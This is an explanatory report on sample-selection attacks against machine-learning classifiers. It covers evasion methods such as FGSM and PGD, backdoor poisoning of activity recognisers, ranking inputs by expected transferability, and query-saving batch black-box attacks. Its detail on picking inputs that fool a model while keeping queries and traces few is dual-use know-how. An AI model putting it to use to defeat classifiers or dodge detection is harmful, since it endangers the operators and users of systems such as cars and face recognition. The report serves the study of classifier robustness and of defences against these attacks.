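# Sample-selection attacks on machine-learning classifiers

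## Two ways to attack a classifier, and what selection adds

A sample-selection attack on a machine-learning classifier gets its strength from choosing which inputs, training examples or moments in a signal to alter. The phrase is a description, not an established term, and researchers have published such methods under names such as online attacks, batch attacks and data-efficient backdoor attacks. Most research on attacking classifiers is about how to alter an input that the attacker already has.

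A classifier is a program that labels each input with one of a fixed set of categories. In machine learning, an algorithm trains the classifier by adjusting the numbers inside the model to make its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the trained model labels correctly.

### A wearable that recognises activities

*Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems* (Sah and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) used a public dataset of 30 people who wore a smartphone at the waist while they stood, sat, lay down, walked, climbed stairs, and descended stairs. An accelerometer recorded acceleration along three axes 50 times a second. Each input to the classifier is a window of 128 readings, or 2.56 seconds. It contains 384 numbers, 128 for each axis, and the classifier labels it as one of the six activities.

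Those 384 numbers are the coordinates of a point in 384-dimensional space. The classifier divides this space into regions, each labeled with an activity, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet. A small change can move a window across the boundary if the window is close to it, while a window deep inside its region needs a large change.

"Sample" can mean a whole window, as when machine-learning researchers say the smartphone dataset has 10,299 samples, or a single reading, as when engineers talk about sampling a sensor at 50 Hz. To avoid confusion, this report uses "input" for the window, "measurement" for the reading, and "example" for an input in the training data.

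"Filter" is ambiguous too. It can mean processing a signal, usually to remove noise, which may change every measurement without removing any input. It can also mean sifting a dataset and discarding whole items. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the word in this second sense, for dropping the poisoned examples that contribute least to an attack.

### Evasion and backdoors

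An evasion attack happens after training, when the model is in use. The attacker makes a small change to an input, called a perturbation, so that the model gives it a wrong label. For example, slightly shifting the readings in a window of walking data might make the model output "sitting". The attack is targeted if the attacker wants one particular label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

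A backdoor attack begins earlier, when the attacker adds a distinctive pattern, the trigger, to some of the training examples. The model learns to associate the trigger with a label the attacker has chosen, so it outputs that label when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that only backdoor attacks require control of both the training data and the trained model's inputs. The poisoning is called dirty-label if the attacker also gives the altered examples the chosen label, and clean-label if they keep their correct labels. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker alters.

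A backdoor has to work without spoiling the model, since poor performance on ordinary data attracts attention. Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih (2026), in *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, planted a backdoor in an activity recogniser through the artificial motion recordings used to train it. They poisoned 10% of the data and reported that the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. On clean recordings of car assembly workers, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.986 to 0.961. On a dataset of daily activities it fell from 0.933 to 0.873, a loss that a careful operator could notice.

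Papers differ in how they use the word "backdoor". Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, apply it to an attack on smartwatch recordings that changes neither the training data nor the model. Their attacker trains a generator that adds a new perturbation to each recording on its way to a cloud classifier. This is evasion as Vassilev and colleagues define it.

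Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. A black-box attacker can build perturbations against their own model, called a surrogate, and try the altered inputs on the target. Success that carries over to the target is called transfer. Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested transfer using 45 summary statistics of each window, scaled between −1 and 1. They built altered inputs against a neural network and passed them to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. With one multi-step method, 90% of the inputs fooled the forest when any wrong label counted, and 42% did when the label had to be "sitting".

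### The standard evasion problem

Suppose that an input x has the correct label y, and that a model f classifies it. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The standard attack looks for a perturbation δ that solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make to any one input. The bars stand for a norm, a measure of size. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, and the Euclidean norm is the straight-line distance between the original and the altered input. A third measure, written ℓ0, counts how many numbers have changed. It matters for attacks that alter only a few measurements in a signal.

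Two methods of attacking a classifier recur throughout the literature on selection. One is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇L, to determine whether raising or lowering each number in the input increases the loss. It then moves every number by ε in the direction that increases the loss, in a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

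Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient before each one. If a step moves the input outside the perturbation budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM's designers built it for speed rather than to find the smallest possible change. How much this weakens the attack depends on the task. In Sah and Ghasemzadeh's experiments on the smartphone data, FGSM made their neural network mislabel 95% of the inputs, and a 50-step relative of PGD made it mislabel nearly all of them. When the attacker wanted the label "sitting", FGSM succeeded 37% of the time and the 50-step method 99%. Their perturbation budget was generous, at 0.5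 on a scale 2 units wide.

### The selection problem

Now suppose that the attacker faces n inputs and may alter at most k of them. The number k is the selection budget, and the attacker's problem becomes:

choose a set S of at most k inputs, and a perturbation δᵢ with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each input i in S, so as to maximise the number of inputs in S for which f(xᵢ + δᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

Standard attacks fix the set of attacked inputs S in advance, as either every input or a random subset, and optimise only the perturbation δ. Selection attacks optimise S and may leave the perturbation method unchanged. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) states the problem with the perturbation method held fixed. Its objective is to maximise the total loss over S rather than the number of mistakes, which lets the attacker rank inputs more finely. However, a high loss is only a proxy for a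 wrong label, and a less reliable one if the attacker has to measure it on a surrogate model.

In an evasion attack, altering one input does not affect how the model labels another, so an attacker with full knowledge could find the best perturbation for each input, rank the results and take the top k. In practice, the attacker may not know the target's loss, or may have to decide about one input before the next arrives.

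Backdoors are harder because all the poisoned examples shape the same model, and the value of each depends on the others. Xia and colleagues frame the problem as a search for a fixed number of poisoned examples that maximise the share of trigger-bearing test inputs given the attacker's label, while keeping clean accuracy above a floor. Scoring one candidate set exactly requires training a model on it, and there are more than 10¹²⁰⁰ ways to pick 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. According to Xia and colleagues, nearly all earlier backdoor attacks used randomly chosen examples.

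### Ten inputs and a straight boundary

A linear classifier is the simplest case that shows what selection adds. It computes a score w·x + b for an input x, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant, and outputs one label if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. If w has length 1, the absolute value of the score is the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary. Adding a perturbation δ to x shifts the score by w·δ. For a δ of fixed length, this shift is largest when δ points in the same direction as w or the opposite direction. A perturbation of length ε can therefore change the label of exactly those inputs that lie closer to the boundary than ε.

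In this example, ten correctly labelled inputs lie at distances 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0, with ε = 0.25 and k = 3. Only the first three are within ε.

| Inputs the attacker alters | Number altered | Number fooled | Success among altered inputs | Share of all ten fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 10 | 3 | 30% | 30% |
| Three at random (average) | 3 | 0.9 | 30% | 9% |
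| The three nearest the boundary | 3 | 3 | 100% | 30% |

The whole gain comes from the choice of S. The perturbation is already the best possible one, so neither a different perturbation method nor selection could fool a fourth input at this budget. Selection lets the attacker avoid spending attempts on the other seven inputs. A random choice of three includes no vulnerable inputs in 29% of cases and all three in one case out of 120. An attacker who tries the ten inputs in random order needs 8.25 attempts on average to find all three.

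The attacker can also use selection to make smaller changes. Fooling the classifier on the three nearest inputs takes a mean change of about 0.12, compared with 0.815 for all ten.

These figures depend on a tight perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that under the maximum norm many tiny changes add up, so the score can shift by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the inputs in the example were windows of 384 numbers with weights of equal size, that sum would be about 19.6. Changing each number by 0.013 would then be enough to fool the classifier on the same three inputs, and changing each by just over 0.10 would fool it on all ten, so selection could not raise the success rate. Real classifiers can be this fragile. With ε = 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, FGSM raised the error of a linear model that separates handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Choosing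 among those images could raise the attacker's success by at most one percentage point.

Selection can add much more when a typical attempt fails. Mladenovic and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been hardened by training on altered images. With FGSM and ten attempts, attacks on randomly chosen images succeeded 32% of the time on average, and attacks on the best choice of images succeeded every time.

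### Cost, visibility, success rates and goals

Selection reduces the number of queries and altered inputs an attack needs, but not necessarily the computing time, since the attacker may have to work out a perturbation for every candidate to rank them. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measured the reduction in queries against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier. The attacker had 1,000 images and wanted any ten that would fool the classifier. This took an average of 100.8 queries when the attacker tried the images in random order, and 20.4 when the attacker started with those that most easily fooled its own models.

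The two budgets hide an attack from different kinds of inspection. A small ε makes each altered input hard to tell from the original, which helps against a defender who examines inputs one at a time. A small k leaves fewer traces for a defender who keeps records across many inputs. Mladenovic and colleagues give this as the main reason for an attacker to alter only some inputs. In their example, the attacker intercepts the data passing from a car's sensors to its control system. Each additional altered input adds to the risk of discovery, which may end the attack.

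The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that receive the label the attacker wants, or any wrong label if the attack is untargeted. This rate needs more careful interpretation when the attacker chooses which inputs to attack. In the ten-input example, it rises from 30% to 100%, although the classifier is no weaker and the attack succeeds on the same three inputs. A rate of 100% on chosen inputs therefore describes the most vulnerable part of the data, and it means little unless n and k are also reported.

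Inputs that the model already gets wrong can also inflate an attack's success rate. Sah and Ghasemzadeh divide the number of fooled inputs by the number of all inputs. Their neural network mislabelled about 18% of unaltered test windows in the smartphone dataset, so the formula, read literally, gives a success rate of about 18% even without an attack. *OASIS* (2026), which attacks text classifiers, skips such inputs and leaves them out of the count. Excluding them matters more when an attacker selects which inputs to alter, because ranking by loss tends to put existing mistakes at the top.

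Selection can reverse which of two perturbation methods works better. Mladenovic and colleagues used a surrogate to perturb images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and submitted 1,000 of them to the target. When they chose the images at random, PGD fooled the target 73.8% of the time and FGSM 65.0%. When they chose by loss on the surrogate instead, FGSM reached 95.8% and PGD 76.4%. They attribute such reversals to PGD perturbations that produce a high loss on the surrogate but still fail on the target, so the loss does not reliably show which images to pick.

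Whether sample selection helps depends on what the attacker wants. It helps most when the attacker needs many mistakes and does not care which. An attacker who needs every input to fail cannot skip the hard ones, but can give them more computing time. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) does this for attacks that hide people from image detectors, after estimating how hard each image is. Other attackers value some mistakes above others. *Learning to Attack* (2026) scores each possible moment of attack by its chance of success, its impact and how well it would escape notice. Its target is a system that learns from rewards which option to pick, not a classifier, but the same scoring could replace the simple count of fooled inputs.

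Selection doesn't help an attacker who must fool the classifier on one particular input. If that input is a recording at distance 1.3 from the boundary, the attacker needs an ε large enough to cover that distance, even if other recordings lie closer. Selection does help if the attacker has some freedom over timing. For example, a person who wants a gait-recognition system to accept them once, at any point during a day, can wait for a window of walking that happens to fall near the boundary.

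## Why some inputs are easier to fool than others

In the ten-input example, how hard an input is to fool depends only on its distance to the boundary. A black-box attacker faces two boundaries, the surrogate's and the target's, and can examine only the surrogate's. An altered input that fools a model is called an adversarial example. One built on the surrogate transfers only if the same change also moves the input across a boundary in the target.

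### Distance, direction and shared weaknesses

For example, suppose the surrogate and the target are both linear classifiers, with weight vectors of length 1 separated by an angle θ. Moving an input by ε straight towards the surrogate's boundary shifts the target's score by only ε · cos θ, so the target mislabels the input only if it lies closer than that to the target's boundary. With ε = 0.25 and θ = 60°, that distance is 0.125. If the ten distances in the earlier example are distances to the target's boundary, the attack fools two inputs. It would fool three if the two weight vectors pointed the same way.

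Neural networks have curved boundaries, so both distance and alignment vary from one input to the next. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) summarises two earlier results on how attacks transfer between models. Demontis and colleagues linked transfer to the size of the target's gradients, the alignment between the two models' gradients, and the variance of the loss surface the attacker uses to build the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues found that altered inputs that transfer can fill a continuous region of about 25 dimensions. The more dimensions these regions have, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap.

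It is less clear why models share weak regions at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a suggestion by Ilyas and colleagues that the weakness comes from the data. On this view, networks of different designs learn the same fragile patterns because they learn from the same images.

Training methods also affect how easily altered images fool a network. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, altered 2,000 ImageNet photographs using small surrogate networks and tested the results on larger ones. Some surrogates and some targets had been hardened by training on altered images. Hardened targets still labelled 48.1% of the images correctly when the surrogate was an ordinary network, but only 13.2% when the surrogate was also hardened. A surrogate's own resistance to attack seems to matter less. *On the Trade-Off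 Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link, among 68 defended CIFAR-10 models, between a surrogate's robustness and how well its altered images fooled other models.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar overlap among purifiers, which try to remove perturbations before an image reaches the classifier. Images built to get past one purifier fooled systems with other purifiers an average of 80.4% of the time, at a small perturbation budget of 4/255. All the systems used the same classifier, which made transfer easier.

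### Fragile and stubborn photographs

In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) examined how much harder some ordinary photographs are to attack than others. They used the 19,025 ImageNet validation images, about 38% of the set, that seven networks all labelled correctly. The networks ranged from AlexNet, an early design, to two vision transformers, ViT-B and the larger ViT-L, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

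The study used three attacks: PGD; MI-FGSM, a related method that carries momentum over from earlier steps; and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network. No pixel could change by more than 38 on a scale from 0 to 255. The study generated altered images on each of seven networks and tested them on the other six, giving 42 ordered pairs of networks per attack. A transfer counted as successful if the target network gave any wrong label.

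The three attacks produced 825,005 altered images that transferred from one network to another, counting each pair of networks separately. MI-FGSM accounted for 535,775 of them, or 67% of its possible transfers, compared with 22% for PGD and 14% for Carlini-Wagner. Some photographs transferred far more often than others. Averaged over the three attacks, 1,743 photographs transferred in more than 25 of the 42 pairs, and 585 transferred in fewer than five.

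Many images were misclassified without an attack. Ozbulak and colleagues added random noise, or raised or lowered every pixel by the same amount, within the same limit of 38. This changed the label that at least one of the seven networks gave to 9,615 images, about half of the total. The figure is high partly because they tried up to 11 draws of one kind of noise and counted an image if any network got it wrong. Even so, PGD attacks transferred much more often from these images than from the rest.

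A less compute-intensive way to find fragile images is to divide a model's second-highest class probability by its highest. If a network gives an unaltered photograph a 48% probability of being one breed of cat and 45% of being another, the ratio is 0.94, and the image probably lies near the boundary between the two. Across the three attacks, the correlation between this ratio and the number of successful transfers ranged from 0.42 to 0.58. Images with a high ratio also needed smaller changes.

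The table gives the average transfer rates between the two vision transformers. The easiest tenth is the 1,904 images with the highest ratios, and the hardest tenth is the 1,904 with the lowest.

| Built on → tested on | Attack | All images | Easiest tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B → ViT-L | PGD | 44.7% | 72.8% | 27.5% |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | Carlini-Wagner | 14.6% | 44.2% | 3.8% |
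| ViT-B → ViT-L | MI-FGSM | 63.6% | 75.7% | 50.3% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | PGD | 67.2% | 86.0% | 52.6% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | Carlini-Wagner | 26.7% | 56.9% | 12.3% |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | MI-FGSM | 84.6% | 91.2% | 78.4% |

The gap between easy and hard inputs can be much wider when the networks are less similar. Ozbulak and colleagues used PGD to create adversarial images on ViT-L and tested them on AlexNet. In the easiest tenth, 88.2% of the images transferred, compared with 1.7% in the hardest tenth.

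### Reading published success rates

The choice of images can matter as much as the choice of attack. When attacks were transferred from ViT-B to ViT-L, PGD was three times as successful as the Carlini-Wagner attack on the full set of images, but Carlini-Wagner did about as well on the easiest tenth as PGD did on the full set. Success rates are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same images.

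Random selection removes most of this problem if the set is large. Ozbulak and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of 1,000 images and found that transfer rates could differ between sets by up to 12.5 percentage points. The transfer rate for PGD from ViT-B to ViT-L, for example, ranged from 38.7% to 51.2%. But these are the lowest and highest of 10,000 results, and ordinary sampling error would produce a range almost as wide. With that sampling error, 95% of pairs of sets would differ by less than about 4.3 points. With 100 images per set, the figure rises to about 14 points, enough to reverse the order of two similar attacks.

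Ozbulak and colleagues reduced the largest gap to 7.6 points by dropping images with very high or very low ratios. This makes benchmarks more stable, but it also removes the images an attacker would most like to use.

Another solution is to test every attack on the same images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 100 attacks on the same 1,000 images, so differences between the attacks' results don't come from differences between images. With ResNet-50, a widely used image network, as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled another conventional network, VGG-16, 57.9% of the time and a vision transformer 14.5% of the time. These rates are still averages over the whole set, and an attacker who can choose images from it may do considerably better.

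Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a perturbation budget of 16/255, a common choice and the one used by Wang, Ge and colleagues, can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. They instead recommend 4/255, and count only inputs that every system in the comparison labels correctly before the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues apply the same correctness rule but allow changes of up to 38/255, so some of their transfers may reflect general damage to the image.

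The correctness rule is itself a form of selection. Besides excluding images that a model already misclassifies, it tends to remove images near a decision boundary, since at least one model is likely to get them wrong. Models are probably harder to fool on the remaining images than on a typical photograph, and adding more models to the comparison strengthens this effect.

### Can an attacker tell which inputs will transfer?

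Ozbulak and colleagues show that some images are easier to attack than others, but an attacker needs to know which ones before trying them on the target. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that predicting whether an individual altered input will fool the target is practically impossible. They reason that training data largely fix the position of the classifier's decision boundary where the data are plentiful, but where they are sparse, training barely changes the network's random starting weights, so the boundary's position is partly random. An attacker who knows the target's design and training data still does not know those weights.

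To test this, they trained 102 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design and data but different starting weights, using two as surrogates and 100 as targets. They chose 100 images and built 100 altered versions of each image on each surrogate, pairing versions made with the same attack settings. They measured how often the two versions in a pair had the same result, which they call surrogate agreement.

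Agreement was 80% for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones. Most of this agreement came from altered images that failed with both surrogates. After Katzir and Elovici excluded the altered images that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27% for untargeted attacks and 14% for targeted ones.

The low figures are strong evidence that success depends on accidents of training, but weaker evidence that attackers cannot choose images well, because the experiment compared the results of two surrogates and did not test any method of prediction. The excluded cases, in which the attack failed with both surrogates, also matter to an attacker with many images, who gains a lot from avoiding hopeless ones. The 80% and 27% figures together imply that these shared failures made up about 73% of the untargeted results. The attack method also follows the surrogate's boundary and leaves altered images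 just beyond it, where a slight difference in the target's boundary is enough to undo the attack. An attacker with budget to spare could push the images further.

An earlier experiment of theirs with handwritten digits helps explain why selection can work. They made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 images and tested them on 100 networks. The share of networks that an altered image fooled had a standard deviation of 0.18 overall, but only 0.02 on average among versions of the same image. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 0.45 and 0.19. Most of the variation is therefore between images rather than between perturbations of the same image.

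### Ranking by expected transfer

In *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) treat an attacker's unknown target as a random draw from the models it might plausibly be. They define an altered input's expected transferability as the probability that it fools a model drawn this way.

The attacker estimates it as follows:

1. Build an altered version of each image on one surrogate.
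2. Give each altered image to several other surrogates, and record the probability p that each one assigns to the correct label.
3. Score the altered image by the average of 1 − p across those models.
4. Sort by score and use the top k.

Scoring images by probabilities avoids ties. If the attacker only counted how many of three models an altered image fooled, there would be four possible scores, and thousands of images might share the highest one.

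Levy and colleagues used three models for ranking, generally with different designs from the target, and excluded images that the target already mislabelled. On ImageNet, using PGD with a budget of 4/255, altered images made with ViT-B fooled ResNet-18, a smaller network, 44.2% of the time without ranking. The success rate was 94.3% for the top-ranked 20% and 99.5% for the top 5%. Across all 25 pairings of surrogate and target, the top 5% succeeded at least 93% of the time, compared with 20% to 60% without ranking.

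Levy and colleagues also ranked images using a single surrogate, either by how unsure it was about the unaltered image or by how much random noise affected its confidence. These rankings were a poor guide, helping in only 45 of 100 combinations of dataset, surrogate and target, and only when the attacker used a single image. Ozbulak's probability ratio did succeed, but Levy and colleagues note that the earlier work relied on the target's own outputs, which their attacker cannot see.

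Some invented numbers help reconcile the two positions. Suppose an attacker has 100 altered images, of which 20 each have an 80% chance of fooling the target and 80 each have a 10% chance. On average, ten images chosen at random would produce 2.4 successes, and ten from the better group would produce eight. The ranking more than triples the average number of successes, but each chosen image still has a 20% chance of failing, and the ranking can't be used to tell which ones will. Several images may also fail together, because the attacker faces one real target, which may differ from all the surrogates in the same way.

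Whether that is good enough depends on how serious a failure would be for the attacker. Katzir and Elovici consider someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, and say that even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable. An attacker who can tolerate some failures would find those odds useful, and a good ranking also reduces the number of queries. The ImageNet results go well beyond 80%, so "practically impossible" is too strong for an attacker who can choose among many images and has suitable surrogates, though it remains reasonable for one who needs certainty about a particular image.

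Ranking helps less when an attacker has only one image to work with. Levy and colleagues generated 27 perturbations for each image and used the same scores to pick the best one. This helped in many cases, but less than choosing among images did. That fits Katzir and Elovici's experiments, which found little variation within each image.

Rankings also depend on how well the surrogates represent the target. On a set of about 3,000 road-sign images, altered images built on DenseNet-121 fooled a vision transformer only 1.7% of the time. The rate rose to 20% for the top-ranked 5% of images, compared with 33% for a perfect ranking. Levy and colleagues suspect that the small dataset produced surrogates with poorly aligned loss surfaces. Rankings can also be unreliable when the target is a different type of model from the surrogates. When Katzir and Elovici tested their altered digits on random forests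 and neural networks, the correlation between the two sets of transfer rates was only 0.24, so a ranking based on neural networks would poorly predict which digits fool a random forest.

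## Choosing targets from a stored collection

Levy and colleagues' attacker ranks images before contacting the target and sends only the highest-ranked. An attacker with a stored collection can also use the target's replies to decide which inputs to query further. *Adversaries Don't Care About Averages*, by Suya, Evans and Tian, gives the example of insurance fraud with medical images, where each image that fools the classifier is worth money and each query adds to the risk of detection.

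Researchers attacked 500 CIFAR-10 photographs of cats, trying to get a classifier to label each one as a ship. AutoZOOM, an attack that queries the classifier repeatedly, took an average of 4,263 queries per image. About 180 of the attacks failed and were stopped at 10,000 queries each, so the other 320 or so took only about 1,000 on average. To get 50 successes, an attacker could start with the images to which the classifier already gave the highest probability of "ship". This took 3.7% as many queries as attacking the images in random order.

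### Ranking before and after the first query

The later *Hybrid Batch Attacks* combines two kinds of black-box attack. A transfer attack, which relies on surrogates, needs only one query per input but often fails. An optimisation attack such as AutoZOOM estimates the target's gradient from its outputs. It nudges the input by a small amount h in a random direction u and measures how much the probability p of a label changes:

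estimated gradient = u · [p(x + hu) − p(x)] / h

The attack moves the input according to this estimate and repeats the process. It succeeds more often than a transfer attack but can take thousands of queries.

Suya and colleagues assume that the attacker has surrogates for the same task and can see the target's probability for every label. Their batch attack works as follows:

1. Attack every candidate on several surrogates at once, using up to 100 steps of PGD.
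2. Put the candidates that fooled the most surrogates first. Among those that fooled the same number, put the ones that took the fewest PGD steps first.
3. Send each altered candidate to the target once, in that order, and stop if enough of them succeed.
4. Otherwise, rank the failures by the target's loss, calculated from the probabilities returned in step 3.
5. Run an optimisation attack on the failure with the lowest loss, starting from its altered version. Move to the next one after a success or when the attack reaches its query limit.

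The ranking in step 2 is based on a guess that an input that quickly fools the surrogates also has a large vulnerable region in the target. Suya and colleagues tried ranking by the surrogates' loss, or by the gap between their two highest probabilities, and found little difference.

The loss in step 4 depends on the attacker's goal. If f(x)ᵢ is the target's probability for label i, y is the correct label and t is the label the attacker wants, then:

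untargeted: ℓ(x, y) = max(0, log f(x)ᵧ − log of the highest probability among the other labels)

targeted: ℓ(x, t) = max(0, log of the highest probability among the other labels − log f(x)ₜ)

Unlike the loss L in the standard evasion problem, this loss shrinks as the attack gets closer to success. Suppose the target gives one altered image a 60% probability for its correct label and 30% for the runner-up, and another image 90% and 5%. The untargeted losses are log 2 ≈ 0.69 and log 18 ≈ 2.89, so the attacker works on the first image. This loss gives the same information as Ozbulak's probability ratio, but is measured on the altered image.

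### How many queries ranking saves

The earlier comparison of 20.4 and 100.8 queries against a hardened CIFAR-10 model covers only the single queries in step 3. The table adds results for other numbers of successes and for a second set of surrogates, hardened like the target.

| Successes wanted | Ordinary surrogates, ranked | Ordinary surrogates, random order | Hardened surrogates, ranked | Hardened surrogates, random order |
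|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11.4 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 20.4 | 100.8 | 11.8 | 26.0 |
| 20 | 54.2 | 199.6 | 25.6 | 50.4 |
| 50 | 218.2 | 496.6 | 63.8 | 124.2 |

With ordinary surrogates, ranking cuts the number of queries needed for ten successes to a fifth, but the number needed for 50 falls by only a little over half, because the attacker runs out of easy images. Good surrogates matter about as much as good ranking. About 407 of the 1,000 images transferred from the hardened surrogates, compared with 101 from the ordinary ones, so with hardened surrogates even an attacker who tried images in random order got ten successes in 26 queries. Katzir and Elovici's doubts about predicting individual transfers matter less here, since a wrong prediction wastes one query.

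Ranking saves far more queries once the optimisation attack begins. With ordinary surrogates, finding ten more successes among the failures took 26,336 queries when the attack tried them in random order, 3,465 when it reused the surrogate ranking, and 1,248 when it ranked them by the target's loss. One response from the target was therefore a better guide than the surrogate ranking, but an attacker who sees only labels can't calculate the target's loss.

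Suya and colleagues also compare the 20.4 queries for ten successes with the 24,054 needed by an attacker who works in random order and runs a full optimisation attack on each failure before trying the next image. Most of the difference comes from querying every image once before querying any again, which reduces the total to 100.8 even in random order, and the rest comes from ranking the images.

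On ImageNet, ranking accounts for a larger share of the saving in queries. The attacker had 100 photographs and wanted each one to receive the label to which the target model gave the lowest probability. Ten successes took 78,844 queries with the full method and 285,855 in random order, a saving of 72%. Only about three of the photographs transferred directly, and each success by optimisation took 31,174 queries on average. An attacker who sent every image once and then attacked the failures in random order would therefore need roughly 218,000 queries for ten successes. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the saving comes from ranking.

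A perfect ranking would save even more queries. Suya and colleagues used NES, another optimisation attack, on the ImageNet photographs that had not transferred, then sorted them by the number of queries each had taken. The lowest tenth took an average of 1,522 queries, against a mean of 14,828 for all 100 photographs. This sorting is possible only in hindsight, because the query counts are not known until the attacks have been run. With AutoZOOM, the attack behind the 72% saving, a perfect ranking would have needed 34,949 queries for ten successes, and the actual ranking needed 2.3 times as many.

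### Where the ranking fails

The target's loss is less useful if the attacker measures it on unaltered photographs. When AutoZOOM started from the original ImageNet images, it needed 32,490 queries to find the first success with the images ranked by loss, compared with 22,178 in random order. Ranking by loss did reduce the number of queries needed for ten successes, from 421,365 to 257,594. Suya and colleagues suspect that ImageNet models overfit to natural photographs, which makes their probabilities a poor measure of how hard an image is to attack. Altered images look less like the training data, so the loss works better on them.

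Attackers might also try to improve their surrogates by retraining them on the target's replies. With NES, this raised the transfer rate on handwritten digits from 60.6% to 77.9%, but on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model it lowered the rate from 65.6% to 33.4%, possibly because the altered images are too similar to each other to make good training data.

The query counts are dated. Suya and colleagues did not use surrogate gradients to guide the optimisation attack because they found them almost at right angles to the target's gradients. Later attacks do use surrogates at this stage, and *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, ranks several of them among the most query-efficient. If a typical image takes fewer queries to attack, ranking the images saves fewer queries.

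Suya and colleagues also count every query equally, although some may be more likely to attract attention than others. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) adapts existing attacks to give queries different weights, and reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings. It changes how the attack searches for a perturbation, not which image it attacks, but an attacker could apply the same idea to a collection by ranking images by the expected total weight of their queries instead of the number.

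### Estimating difficulty without a trial attack

An attacker with full access to the model can estimate how hard an image is without attacking it first. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* does this for a detector that reports a person when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Let g be the logarithm of the confidence divided by the threshold, b the length of the gradient of g, and κ the curvature of g in the direction in which it falls fastest. After a move of length r in that direction, g becomes roughly g − br + ½κr². This reaches zero, and the person disappears from the output, at:

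r = 2g / (b + √(b² − 2κg))

If the curvature is zero, r is g/b, which for a linear classifier is the exact distance to the boundary. On a set of road scenes, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.975 with the number of steps PGD needed. For TOG, an attack designed for object detectors, the correlation was 0.607. Giving harder images more steps saved PGD 11.4 steps per image at the same success rate. A black-box attacker would have to calculate the estimate on a surrogate model.

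### TSFool: using the model's own mistakes

*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses a different way of choosing targets to attack recurrent neural networks that classify time series, such as heart recordings. A recurrent network reads a recording one measurement at a time, updates a list of numbers called its hidden state, and assigns a label based on the final state.

TSFool looks for recordings that resemble others in their class but that the network mislabels. To find them, it builds a simpler model called an intervalised weighted finite automaton, which moves between a limited number of states. TSFool divides the range of possible measurements into narrow intervals, each a tenth as wide as the average change from one measurement to the next. It then groups the network's hidden states by the most likely labels and their rounded probabilities. For each interval, it counts how often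 a measurement in that interval moves the network from one group to another, and turns the counts into a table of probabilities, E. To classify a recording, the automaton starts with a vector s that marks the initial state and multiplies it by the table for each measurement in turn, then by a table O that converts states into label probabilities:

label probabilities = s · E₁ · E₂ · … · E_T · O

Because the automaton groups recordings by their raw measurements, Wang, Du and colleagues expect it to compare them more as a person would. When the automaton labels a recording correctly and the network does not, TSFool uses that recording as a guide and targets the closest recording that has the same true label and that the network labels correctly.

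TSFool moves the target towards the guide, narrowing down the point between them where the network's label changes. It stops just short of that point and adds a little random noise to push the target across. It repeats the last step to produce several altered versions of each target.

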